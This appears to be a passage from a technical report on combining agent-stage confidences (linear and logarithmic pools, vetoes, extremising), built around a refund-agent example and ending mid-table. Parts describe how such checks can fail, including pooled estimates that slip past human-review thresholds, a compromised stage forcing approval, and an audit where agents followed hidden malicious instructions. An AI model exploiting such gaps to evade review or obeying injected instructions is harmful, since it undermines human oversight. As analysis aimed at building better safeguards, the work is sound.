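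A large group of models can still fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The ten-stage example had the same difficulty, and Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine the joint failure rate of three or more models. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

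Errors are even more correlated in forecasts of real events. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula Kohli uses, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so differences in the questions may partly explain the gap.

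Han recommends making checkers less alike by changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence. The results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest that changing only the model family does little, although they tested fixed claims rather than one model's review of another's work. A checker that reads the same conversation as the refund agent may misunderstand the customer in the same way. One that looks up earlier refunds in the payment provider's records could catch a duplicate refund that the conversation doesn't reveal.

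## Should one stage with zero confidence stop the run?

Suppose the refund agent gains a fifth stage, which checks the payment provider's records for earlier refunds. It finds that the shop has already refunded this order and reports a confidence of zero. The product of the five confidences and the logarithmic pool are then both zero, whatever the other four stages reported. The linear pool with equal weights is still 0.69. Unlike the linear pool, the product rule and the logarithmic pool have a veto, meaning that one stage at zero forces the combined estimate to zero.

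### When the linear pool can still block a run

A stage at zero can still stop the agent under the linear pool if the shop sets a high enough threshold for acting alone. If a stage with weight w reports zero, the pool is the weighted sum of the other confidences. None of those can exceed 1, so

linear pool ≤ total weight of the other stages = 1 − w

If a stage with weight w has zero confidence, the weighted average can't exceed 1 − w, so it always stays below a threshold higher than that. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.90, this holds for pipelines of up to nine stages. With twenty stages, the average can reach 0.95 even though one stage has zero confidence.

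A low confidence c in a stage with weight w can have the same effect, because the pool is then at most 1 − w(1 − c). With four equally weighted stages and a threshold of 0.90, any stage below 0.60 keeps the agent from acting alone. With eight equally weighted stages, the cutoff drops to 0.20. A developer who splits stages into smaller ones can therefore weaken this protection without noticing.

### A stage at exactly 1

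Under the logarithmic pool, a stage with a confidence of exactly 1 forces the result to 1, because its odds of success are infinite. If the refund agent reported 1.00 for reading the request, the pooled confidence would be 1 even with a payment confidence of 0.01. Lee and colleagues define the veto as a member's power to rule out an outcome by giving it zero probability. A stage that reports 1 vetoes failure in this sense, because it gives failure zero probability.

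If one stage reports 0 and another reports 1, the logarithmic pool is undefined. The geometric means for success and failure are both zero, so rescaling them requires dividing zero by zero. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every outcome has a positive probability, but an agent that answers in whole percentages can easily report 0 at one stage and 100 at another. In much numerical software the result is "not a number", and testing whether it is less than 0.90 returns false, so a program that sends runs to a person only when the estimate is below 0.90 would not send this one.

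### Just above zero

The rules also give very different estimates when a stage's confidence is close to zero. For example, a run might have ten equally weighted stages, nine at 0.99 and one doubtful.

| Doubtful stage | Product | Geometric mean of probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.975 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.961 |
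| 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.940 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

With the doubtful stage at 0.01, the logarithmic pool gives the highest estimate of the four. The log-odds of 0.99 and 0.01 are 4.6 and −4.6, so the doubtful stage cancels only one of the nine confident ones. The average log-odds is 3.68, or a probability of 0.975. Each further tenfold drop in the doubtful stage's odds divides the pooled odds by only 1.26, the tenth root of ten. The stage's confidence would have to fall below about 4 in a billion to bring the pool below 0.90.

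The logarithmic pool's veto almost vanishes when a stage's confidence is just above zero, so rounding can decide whether the veto applies. An agent limited to whole percentages would round 0.4% to 0 and 0.6% to 1%, making the pool 0 in the first case and 0.975 in the second. Developers also commonly replace zeros with a tiny number so that the logarithm is defined. If that number is one in a million, the pool is 0.940, and the agent may act alone.

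A low-confidence stage has more influence when the run has fewer stages. In the four-stage refund run, a payment confidence of 0.01 would give a logarithmic pool of 0.75.

### The case for a veto

If the run needs a stage and that stage has certainly failed, the run has failed too. In the ten-stage example, the upper Fréchet bound is 0.01, and only the product, of the four rules, stays within it. King and colleagues object to averages because high confidence in most claims can make up for low confidence in one that success requires.

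For forecasts of the whole run, the case for a veto depends on what information the doubtful forecaster has. In Neyman's monster example, each expert should defer to the other about the bed the other has checked. Similarly, other forecasters should defer to a checker that has found the earlier refund in the payment records.

Security is another reason to let one stage stop the run. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents decide whether drones, sensors and other devices on a simulated military network may use its resources. Three "core" agents check identity, certificates and threats. Any one of them can refuse a request, but none can approve one alone, so an attacker who took over only one could block legitimate requests but couldn't grant access. The logarithmic pool lacks this protection, because a compromised stage could force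 approval by reporting 1.

### The case against a veto

A language model is sometimes wrong when it assigns zero confidence. Suppose 85% of 2,000 refunds are good, and a checker assigns zero to 1% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. That is 17 good refunds and 90 bad ones, so a refund with a zero still has a 16% chance of being good. A veto rule sets that chance to 0, and high confidence from the other stages can't raise it. Later evidence can't raise it either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, and zero odds stay at zero.

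Mistaken zeros block more good runs when many stages have a veto. If each of ten stages independently gave a mistaken zero in 1% of good runs, the pipeline would block 9.6% of its good runs.

A zero can also be out of date. The refund agent might forecast a zero chance that the whole run will succeed after a search by email address finds nothing, then find the order by its number and raise its forecast to 0.95. The logarithmic pool of the two forecasts is still zero, even though the agent had more information when it made the second.

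King and colleagues report a real run in which their checker didn't account for an agent's correction. The agent had to create a support case in a simulated business system. It first entered a status that the system rejected as invalid, then corrected it and completed the task. The checker counted the rejection as evidence against the claim that the agent had followed policy, ignored the correction, and scored the claim at 0.10. Two other claims scored 0.95 and 0.93, but the estimate for the successful run was only 0.08.

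For those three claims, the linear pool would be 0.66 and the logarithmic pool 0.75. Both would have been just as high if the agent had never corrected the status, though they seem better because the run succeeded. King and colleagues attribute the error to the missing evidence, and they are probably right, since the policy claim would have deserved a much higher score with the correction included. They note that a person can trace the 0.08 back to this claim, find the correction in the record and overrule the estimate.

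But a low product doesn't always have a single cause. In another successful run, all the claims about the agent's main objective scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but their product was only 0.71. So the shop should keep the separate confidences to let a reviewer tell one serious doubt from many small ones.

### Floors, caps and overriding denials

Some published designs keep part of the veto. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a general architecture for controlling agents, in which a small floor ε replaces any confidence below it:

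combined confidence = max(ε, c₁)^α₁ × … × max(ε, cₖ)^αₖ

The weights α₁ to αₖ sum to 1. This is the geometric mean of probabilities with a floor, not the logarithmic pool. Its components can include the clarity of the request, the quality of the data and the results of checks.

Sharma and Shah don't fix a value for the floor, ε. If one of ten equally weighted components is zero and the rest are 0.99, the combined score is 0.63 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.25 with a floor of one in a million. Both are well below the 0.90 that their sample instructions require, so either floor would block the run. With a floor of 0.01, a component at zero still blocks the run unless its weight is below about 2.3%. Sharma and Shah report no experimental results, so it isn't clear how well the floor works in practice.

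*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) caps the total score instead. The software scores a finished run from 0 to 100 on each of ten aspects and takes a weighted sum. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so a run with zero for security and 100 for everything else would score 92. To prevent this, the software limits the total to 30 whenever security, faithfulness to what the tools returned, or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. Execution integrity measures whether the agent kept to the expected course of action.

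The cap creates a large jump in the total. If every other aspect scores 100, raising the security score from 29.9 to 30 raises the total from 30 to 94.4. The total isn't a probability, so a score of 30 doesn't mean 30% of such runs succeed.

Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks each, and the cap set the total in five of the 45 runs. For four of the models, they also report how the software classified the agent's behaviour. It labelled ten of those 36 runs "unsafe compliance", meaning the agent understood a malicious instruction and followed it anyway. Only three of the ten scored 30 or less, and three scored 90 or 91.

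Two of those three high scores came from a trip-planning task that contained no attack, so the labels may be wrong. The third came from an email task with hidden malicious instructions, where the software labelled Claude Sonnet 5's run unsafe but scored it 91. It capped GPT-5's run at 30, even though it classified that run as safe because the agent had failed to understand the task. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, and each model tried each task only once. We can't tell from these results whether the scores or the labels were wrong, but the cap only applies to a serious failure if the judge scores it low enough.

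In the system by Roy and colleagues, a refusal by any core agent overrides everything else, and the software doesn't compute a score. If all the core agents it consults approve, the software also consults supporting agents, which check for things like software updates and unusual activity. It then averages all the agents' trust scores, weighted by each agent's stated confidence, and compares the result with a threshold, such as 0.85 for a classified network.

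In one example, a drone presents a cloned certificate. The certificate agent approves the request because the certificate is valid. The identity agent refuses it because another session is using the same certificate, but with a confidence of only 0.60. The refusal stands. If the system had averaged the scores instead, two supporting agents with full trust and confidences of 0.95 would have raised the result to 0.82, enough for a zone with a threshold of 0.70.

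A mistaken refusal at 0.60 would be just as final. On 160 synthetic requests, the system wrongly denied 5 of the 80 valid ones and approved 3 of the 80 it should have denied. A conventional program with the same policies made no mistakes and took less than a millisecond, while the agents took about 45 seconds or more in the examples Roy and colleagues timed. The requests suited a conventional program because they listed facts such as whether the certificate was valid, but many of a shop's rules are just as easy to check.

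### A broken rule and a low probability

Suppose the shop lets the agent refund at most 100 dollars, and a customer is owed 150. The agent may be 99% likely to send the right sum to the right account, but it isn't allowed to pay that much. Multiplying the trust estimate by zero would stop the payment but make the estimate a bad forecast of whether the customer gets the right refund. If the shop counts obeying the limit as part of success, zero is the correct forecast. In both cases, ordinary code can check the limit by comparing 150 with 100, without using the agent's confidence.

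Computer security has a similar distinction. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US standards agency's guidance on checking every access request, describes a "trust algorithm" that can weight its sources differently. The guidance also describes minimum requirements for using a resource, such as a ban on connections from overseas. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-207*, a summary of the guidance, distinguishes algorithms that require a request to meet set criteria from those that compare a score with a threshold.

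The four agent designs differ in how far they separate rules from confidence:

| Design | Broken rule | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Lowers the score of a claim | Lowers the product in the same way |
| Sharma and Shah | Excludes the option before scoring | Lowers a geometric mean with a floor |
| Nag and colleagues | Lowers one or more scores and may trigger the cap | Appears beside each score but doesn't affect the total |
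| Roy and colleagues | Leads a core agent to refuse | Reduces an agent's weight in the average, but not the force of a core agent's refusal |

Sharma and Shah separate mandatory constraints from confidence most sharply. Their system gives each mandatory constraint a 1 if an option meets it and a 0 if not, then multiplies these values, so a single 0 excludes the option. In their example, this rules out the service with the highest confidence because it would process the data in the wrong region. They insist that software must not silently turn a hard rule into a penalty. If no option remains, the system can ask for clarification, seek human approval for an exception or stop.

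The distinction is harder to apply when a model has to judge whether the agent broke a rule. In the support-case example, the policy was absolute, but the checker's 0.10 was only an estimate of whether the agent had complied. For the refund agent, a veto is appropriate when code confirms that a payment exceeds the limit or duplicates an earlier refund. When a model only suspects a violation, its low confidence is a good reason to have a person check the evidence before the money is sent.

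## What does research on combining human forecasts show, and does it carry over to agents?

Most research on human forecasts favours the logarithmic pool over the linear pool. Groups of people tend to be underconfident, and the logarithmic pool usually gives more extreme estimates. Language models are more often overconfident, and the linear pool has done about as well or better on their forecasts. All of this research is about combining forecasts of a single event, so it applies to several checkers judging one refund, but not to four stages that each report success at their own step.

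### Comparisons on human forecasts

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their own rule extremises the logarithmic pool by raising its odds to a power a:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

If a is above 1, the estimate moves away from one half, as it does when the pool's weights sum to more than 1. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion of pooling methods, this rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and the ordinary logarithmic pool. The best value of a was between 1.16 and 3.92. For the refund agent, whose logarithmic pool is 0.914, those two values give estimates of 0.94 and 0.9999.

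In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues compared eight rules for combining forecasts on two datasets: 462 events from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters per event, and 500 general-knowledge statements, with about 100 forecasts each. Simon M, a forecaster, ran a similar comparison on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. The typical question had about 80 forecasters. A later comparison on 899 Metaculus questions gave the same scores for the two basic pools and added an extremised linear pool.

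| Data | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Extremised linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 geopolitical events | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| 500 general-knowledge statements | 0.171 | 0.135 | 0.107 |
| 899 Metaculus questions | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.127 |

These are Brier scores, so lower is better. The logarithmic pool beats the linear pool in every row, but the extremised linear pool beats both. That supports an objection by defenders of the linear pool that the logarithmic pool does well on these data only because it makes underconfident forecasts more extreme. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the extremised pool had parameters fitted to past outcomes and the logarithmic pool had none. On Metaculus, those parameters were fitted and tested on the same questions.

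*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool with an example in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and nobody knows which to trust. The logarithmic pool gives 3.2% and the linear pool gives 5.5%. The linear pool's answer is better if only one of the experts deserves trust.

Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found that the mean of probabilities and the logarithmic pool performed about equally well. The individual probabilities stayed between 0.05 and 0.95, where the two rules often nearly agree. For example, the mean of 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.750, and the logarithmic pool gives 0.753.

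The choice and weighting of forecasts can matter more than the formula for pooling them. On the 847 Metaculus questions, switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool improved the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.130. Keeping the linear pool but giving recent forecasts more weight improved it to 0.122. In the Good Judgment data, a plain average of the five forecasters with the best records scored 0.054, better than either the linear or the logarithmic pool of the whole crowd.

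Simon M also tried the geometric mean of probabilities without rescaling. It scored 0.128, slightly better than the logarithmic pool, because Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often events would happen and this mean lowers every estimate. The advantage disappeared when the same forecasts were restated as probabilities that the events would not happen. The unscaled mean could also score well on overconfident agents because it lowers their estimates, without being a better way to combine evidence.

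### Why extremising can help

Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for extremising. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as compression of the probability scale and partly independent information.

Averaging compresses forecasts toward one half because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95, and forecasters are equally likely to err by 0.10 in either direction. Half say 0.85, but the others can't say 1.05, so they say 1. The average is 0.925, which is closer to one half than the evidence supports. This can happen even when all the forecasters have the same evidence.

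The other reason applies only when forecasters know different things. If five people each say 0.6 based on separate evidence, and the event began with an even chance, someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds. That gives 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.88, while either pool gives 0.6.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* calculates how much extremising such forecasts need. In its model, each forecaster sees part of a common stock of evidence and uses that part perfectly. When two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence, the average of their forecasts, on a scale similar to log-odds, typically needs multiplying by 2.65 if they see entirely different evidence, by 1.50 if half of what each sees is shared, and by 1 (no extremising) if they see the same evidence.

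Human teams fit this pattern. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, the tournament's best performers, often needs little or no extremising, because their separate forecasts already use nearly all the available information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise contrasts close collaborators with forecasters who have widely different sources. Pipeline stages that read the same growing history resemble the close collaborators.

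Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) make a more general case in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They imagine an adversary who chooses what each forecaster knows to make the pooled estimate as inaccurate as possible. The main restriction is that each additional forecaster must add less new information than the last. The best defence of the kind they study is to multiply the average's distance from the prior by a factor that approaches 1.73 as the group grows. Their theorem concerns averages of numerical estimates, so applying it to log-odds is only an analogy. Neyman recommends setting the factor from data.

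The analogy worked well on the 899 Metaculus questions. The logarithmic pool, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, scored 0.116. Adding Neyman and Roughgarden's factor improved the score to 0.111 with an even prior, and to 0.106 with a prior of 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". But nobody could have known that share exactly before the questions resolved.

Extremising by a larger factor did not help on Metaculus. When Simon M raised the odds of the unweighted logarithmic pool to the power 2.5, the Brier score went from 0.130 to 0.131 and the log loss worsened from 0.409 to 0.430. A power of about 1.5 did better, but only because it was chosen after the outcomes were known. Simon M then repeatedly used the previous 100 questions to choose a power for later ones. Over the latest 200 or so questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the ordinary logarithmic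 pool.

This probably happened because the forecasters had changed. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would have been too strong later. A team that replaces the model behind its agent could have the same problem much sooner.

### Pooling forecasts from language models

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on prediction-market questions, without letting them search the web. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the linear pool had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. The logarithmic pool did worse than both. Among the ten models that ran in the cloud, the linear pool scored 0.312 and the logarithmic pool 0.360, the reverse of the order found for human forecasts.

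All these scores are bad, since answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25. The linear pool of all 15 models also had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. It probably beat the logarithmic pool because its estimates were less extreme, which helps when forecasts are confident but uninformative. Extremising its estimates would have worsened its score.

Douven also used the outcomes of 160 older questions to fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model. It scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined estimate. The largest weights, positive or negative, tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others', rather than to the most accurate models.

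Peng and colleagues had much more data. From a large, regularly updated collection of forecasting questions, they formed 16 overlapping groups of models, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. For 1,121 pairs of weaker models, they asked how often the two together could match the best single model in their group.

| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs that beat or matched both of their members |
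|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Logarithmic pool, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the linear and logarithmic pools performed similarly. Fitting the weights helped the linear pool far more, possibly because Peng and colleagues didn't require the weights to sum to 1. This let the fitted linear pool lower every forecast towards zero, while the fitted logarithmic pool could only move forecasts towards or away from one half. If most of the questions resolved "no", that would have favoured the linear pool. Their checks suggest that correcting each model individually doesn't generally explain the gains, so combining the models also helped.

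Using more models didn't reliably help. Under the fitted linear pool, some set of two weaker models matched the best model in 11 of 16 groups. That rose to 12 groups with sets of three, then fell back to 11 with sets of four or five. These counts are optimistic because they are based on whichever set in each group did best on the test questions.

Averaging also helps when a developer runs one system several times. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean, the median and a trimmed mean of ten forecasts all had Brier scores of about 0.114 (lower is better), which beat a single forecast picked at random. For the mean, the Brier score guarantees a gain whenever the forecasts differ. If two runs give 0.6 and 0.8, their mean of 0.7 scores 0.01 better than the two do on average, whether or not the event happens, and the gain grows as the forecasts move further apart. But the mean can score worse than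 the better of the two forecasts.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat this simple mean. It also describes how the two methods differ when an attempt crashes and the software records 0.5 in its place. If the other four attempts say 0.95, the crash lowers the simple mean by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by about 4. A shop could avoid this distortion by leaving out the crashed attempt, unless crashes are a sign of difficult refunds.

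### Which results apply to an agent?

When three checkers use different records to estimate whether the same refund will succeed, the situation is close to what the forecasting studies tested. Fitted weights will probably help more than a clever formula. How strongly the studies support extremising, which means pushing the combined estimate closer to 0 or 1, depends on how much evidence the checkers share.

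Whether extremising helps also depends on which way the forecasts err. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex was already far too optimistic, with an average forecast of 0.73. Extremising that average by a power of 2.5, which was reasonable for the geopolitical forecasters, would raise it to 0.92, when it needs to be lowered.

Another difference is the number of forecasts. With hundreds of people, the pattern of disagreement can help improve the estimate. Powell and colleagues found that when a small minority disagreed strongly with the rest, moving the estimate towards the minority improved the Brier score on the Good Judgment data from 0.061 to 0.046. The minority often seemed to have information the others lacked. But they recommend at least 30 forecasts per event for this adjustment. A pipeline with four checkers has too few to tell from the pattern of disagreement alone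 whether a dissenter is informed or faulty.

For local confidences, none of these rules gives the chance that the run succeeds. If the refund agent's four numbers are local, extremising their logarithmic pool by a power of 2.5 gives 0.997, but a refund that needs all four stages has at most a 0.60 chance of succeeding. The successes of different stages aren't independent evidence about one event, so their agreement is no reason to raise the estimate.

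### Why an ideal last report is enough

Run-level confidences do concern one event, but stages of the same run aren't like a panel of separate experts. Let Y be 1 if the refund succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let H₁ to H₄ be the histories available at the four stages. Each history contains everything in the one before. An ideal report at stage t is the expected value of Y given the history:

pₜ = E[Y | Hₜ]

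The law of iterated expectation says that a forecast based on less information equals the average of the better-informed forecasts that might follow it. Before looking up the order, for example, the agent doesn't know whether its next report will be higher or lower, but on average it will be the same. Applied to all four reports, the law gives

E[Y | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄] = E[E[Y | H₄] | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄] = E[p₄ | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄] = p₄

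The first step is valid because the final history determines all four reports. The last step is valid because p₄ is one of the reports already known. So the best estimate from all four reports is the last one, p₄.

Pooling has an exact cost under the Brier score. For any combination P of the four reports,

average of (Y − P)² = average of (Y − p₄)² + average of (P − p₄)²

The cross term is zero because, given the final history, Y − p₄ averages zero while P and p₄ are fixed. The second term on the right is never negative, so a pool can at best do as well as the last report.

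In the earlier example of 100 refunds, the agent forecast 0.85 for all of them at the start. Just before payment, it forecast 0.95 for 80 and 0.45 for the other 20. If those last forecasts are ideal, their Brier score is 0.088. A linear pool of the first and last forecasts with equal weights gives 0.90 for the 80 and 0.65 for the 20, which adds 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010 to the score. The logarithmic pool adds 0.012, and multiplying the two forecasts adds 0.017.

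In *ForecastGym* (2026), averaging four models' final forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.219 (lower is better), about the same as the best single model's 0.217. The market price scored 0.176. An equal blend of the models' average and the price scored 0.189, and a blend with a weight of 0.8 on the price scored 0.179. Neither blend beat the price alone, as one would expect if traders already had nearly all the information the models used.

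### Checking whether the last report is good enough

The last report has to use the full history well. Even a calibrated report may leave out much of what the agent has learned, in which case an earlier, more informative report would improve the estimate.

Iterated expectation suggests two checks. Over many runs, the average of ideal reports should be the same at every stage. Claude's reports in the study by Kaddour and colleagues failed this check, since their average fell steeply during the attempts. The shop can also take refunds with the same last report, say 0.95, and compare those with low earlier reports to those with high ones. If those with low earlier reports fail more often, the last report omits information that the earlier ones contained.

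If the last report is noisy but not biased, asking for it several times and averaging the answers is usually better than averaging it with reports from earlier stages, because every repeat can use the full history. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging five independent repeats cuts its contribution to the Brier score from 0.010 to 0.002. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the repeats share.

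### When later stages lack earlier evidence

The proof no longer applies if a later stage lacks information that an earlier stage had. This can happen when each stage is a separate model call that passes on only a short summary, or when the pipeline drops the oldest text because the history is too long. For example, the order stage might find two customers with similar names and report a 0.70 chance that the refund will succeed, but pass on only an order number. The payment stage, which has no information about the similar names, then reports 0.95.

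Now the earlier report contains evidence that the last one lacks, so using only the last report would miss the warning. Suppose 85% of refunds normally succeed and the two stages' evidence is independent given the outcome. Adding both reports' changes in log-odds to the prior then gives 0.89, while the linear pool gives 0.825 and the logarithmic pool 0.87. If the stages share some evidence, 0.89 may also be wrong, and the shop would have to learn from past runs how much weight to give the earlier report.

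Sometimes no formula can recover the missing information from the reports. Suppose half of customers paid in dollars and half in euros, and the agent prepares half of its refunds in each currency, regardless of how the customer paid. A refund succeeds if the currencies match and fails otherwise. One stage has only the payment currency and another has only the refund currency, so both always report 0.5. The two currencies together determine whether the refund will succeed, but the two reports don't reveal whether they match. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* uses a more abstract example of this kind to show that forecasters' reports alone don't determine the best combined forecast.

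This example also violates the restriction in Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem, because the second currency is informative only to someone who knows the first. Extremising can't help, since raising even odds to any power leaves them even. The developer has to pass the customer's original currency to the payment stage, so that stage can compare the two currencies before reporting a confidence.

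## Which fixed rule has predicted agent success best?

In tests on real agent runs, the best rule has depended on what the confidences measured. When each one was the chance that one necessary condition for success held, multiplying them usually gave the best-calibrated estimate. When agents restated their confidence at every step, the last value alone ranked runs better than averages over several steps. No rule worked reliably on token probabilities. This evidence comes from three experiments published in 2026, none of which combined local confidences from fixed stages like the refund agent's.

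### Multiplying claims about the result

King and colleagues compared rules on two sets of tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym has agents work in simulated business software, such as calendars, email and personnel records, and SWE-Smith consists of synthetic programming problems. Agents built on three models attempted 64 problems from each set, which gave 192 scored runs on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 187 on SWE-Smith. Another model, Qwen-3.8 27B, then split the success of each run into claims and gave each one a confidence. Every rule used the same claims and confidences, so any difference in the scores comes from the rule.

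| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym ECE | EnterpriseOps-Gym AUROC | SWE-Smith ECE | SWE-Smith AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean of all claims | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean, one level at a time | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Minimum (upper Fréchet bound) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
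| Fitted model | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The product had by far the lowest ECE on EnterpriseOps-Gym, and it also scored best there on the quality of accept-or-abstain decisions. On SWE-Smith, only the fitted model had a lower ECE than the product. That model, which Hou and colleagues designed for checking factual claims, learns from labelled statements how a reported confidence relates to the truth, so it isn't a fixed rule.

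The means ranked runs slightly better than the product did. For the geometric mean, the reason must be that runs had different numbers of claims. If a run has m claims, then

product = (geometric mean)^m

If every run had the same number of claims, m, the product and the geometric mean would rank the runs the same way and have the same AUROC. They can disagree when m varies. If one run has four claims at 0.90 and another has ten at 0.92, the geometric mean ranks the second run higher, but the product ranks it lower because it gives the second run 0.43 and the first 0.66. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, penalising runs for having more claims seems to have made the ranking worse. The difference in AUROC could also be chance, since the typical sampling error with 192 runs is about 0.04, and King and colleagues give no intervals for this comparison.

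A developer could lower the geometric mean's estimates without changing their ranking by raising the mean to one fixed power, chosen from past outcomes. King and colleagues didn't test this or any other recalibrated mean, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the product's ECE is low because it treats the claims correctly or because it happens to lower the estimates by about the right amount.

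The product looks weaker when judged by Brier score. The results for the maximum imply that about 40% of runs succeeded on EnterpriseOps-Gym and about 70% on SWE-Smith. Predicting each benchmark's success rate for every run would have produced Brier scores of about 0.24 and 0.21, respectively. The product scored 0.22 on both, so it was no better than a constant prediction on SWE-Smith.

### Did the product win by offsetting overconfidence?

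A product can look calibrated when overconfidence and positive dependence between the claims cancel out. This probably happened to some extent here, because the product's calibration changed a lot with the model that wrote and scored the claims. On 975 further EnterpriseOps-Gym runs, 39% of which succeeded, the products averaged 0.39 when Qwen wrote and scored the claims but only 0.15 when GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-5.6 Sol's products still ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.62 for Qwen's. A team that switched to GPT-5.6 Sol for the better ranking would have to recalibrate.

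Recalibration also removed most of the product's lead over a simpler method, asking Qwen directly for the chance that the whole run had succeeded. King and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both methods, fitted on their development runs. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, it lowered the ECE of the direct forecast from 0.49 to 0.16 and that of the product from 0.13 to 0.07. On SWE-Bench Verified, it made the product slightly worse, raising its ECE from 0.09 to 0.13.

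The arithmetic mean's estimates on EnterpriseOps-Gym must have averaged about 0.9. Temperature scaling couldn't bring them below one half, so Platt scaling would be a fairer test of the arithmetic mean.

The claims also often failed to meet the conditions that justify multiplying their confidences. King and colleagues had three models check a sample of 50 sets of claims that Qwen had written for EnterpriseOps-Gym. On average, only 42% to 64% of the claims in a set were necessary for the broader claim above them, depending on which model judged. When Qwen restated a general claim in terms of the specific task, the meaning stayed the same only 14% to 48% of the time. An unnecessary claim can only lower the product, so including such claims would also have offset overconfidence. Only 3% or 4% of the neighbouring claims compared repeated or contradicted each other, though the claims could still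 have been correlated.

Splitting success into claims did improve calibration. On 495 development runs, King and colleagues showed Qwen the finished claims and evidence and asked for a single confidence score for the run, which gave an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.61. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores gave an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.68. Telling Qwen to reason in terms of claims, without writing them out first, gave the best AUROC of the three, 0.73, but the worst ECE, 0.38.

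Two important gaps remain for someone choosing among the rules in this report. The first is that the table's geometric means are unscaled, so they are not logarithmic pools. With confidences this high, the logarithmic pool would probably have been even more overconfident than the arithmetic mean on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

The claims also mostly concern the final result, and the checker scores them after the run ends. They aren't pipeline stages, so the product's low ECE doesn't show that multiplying every confidence in the log would work.

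### Combining token probabilities across turns

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether the probabilities a model gives to its own words can predict the success of a run. They ran five models on 478 tasks. Of these, 200 came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where agents call software functions over several turns, and the rest were airline, telecom and retail tasks from τ²-Bench.

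They scored each turn in three ways, using only the words of the action and not the reasoning before it. The first score multiplied the token probabilities, the second took their geometric mean so that long actions weren't penalised, and the third measured how strongly the probability was concentrated on one token over its alternatives. They then scored the whole run by taking the first turn's score, the last turn's, the mean or the minimum. Three scores, four rules, five models and four sets of tasks made 240 combinations.

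The table gives the AUROC of the second score, averaged over the five models. The last row shows a different method, in which the model read the record of its run and judged whether it had succeeded. The confidence was the probability it gave to the answer "true".

| Method | Function calling | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
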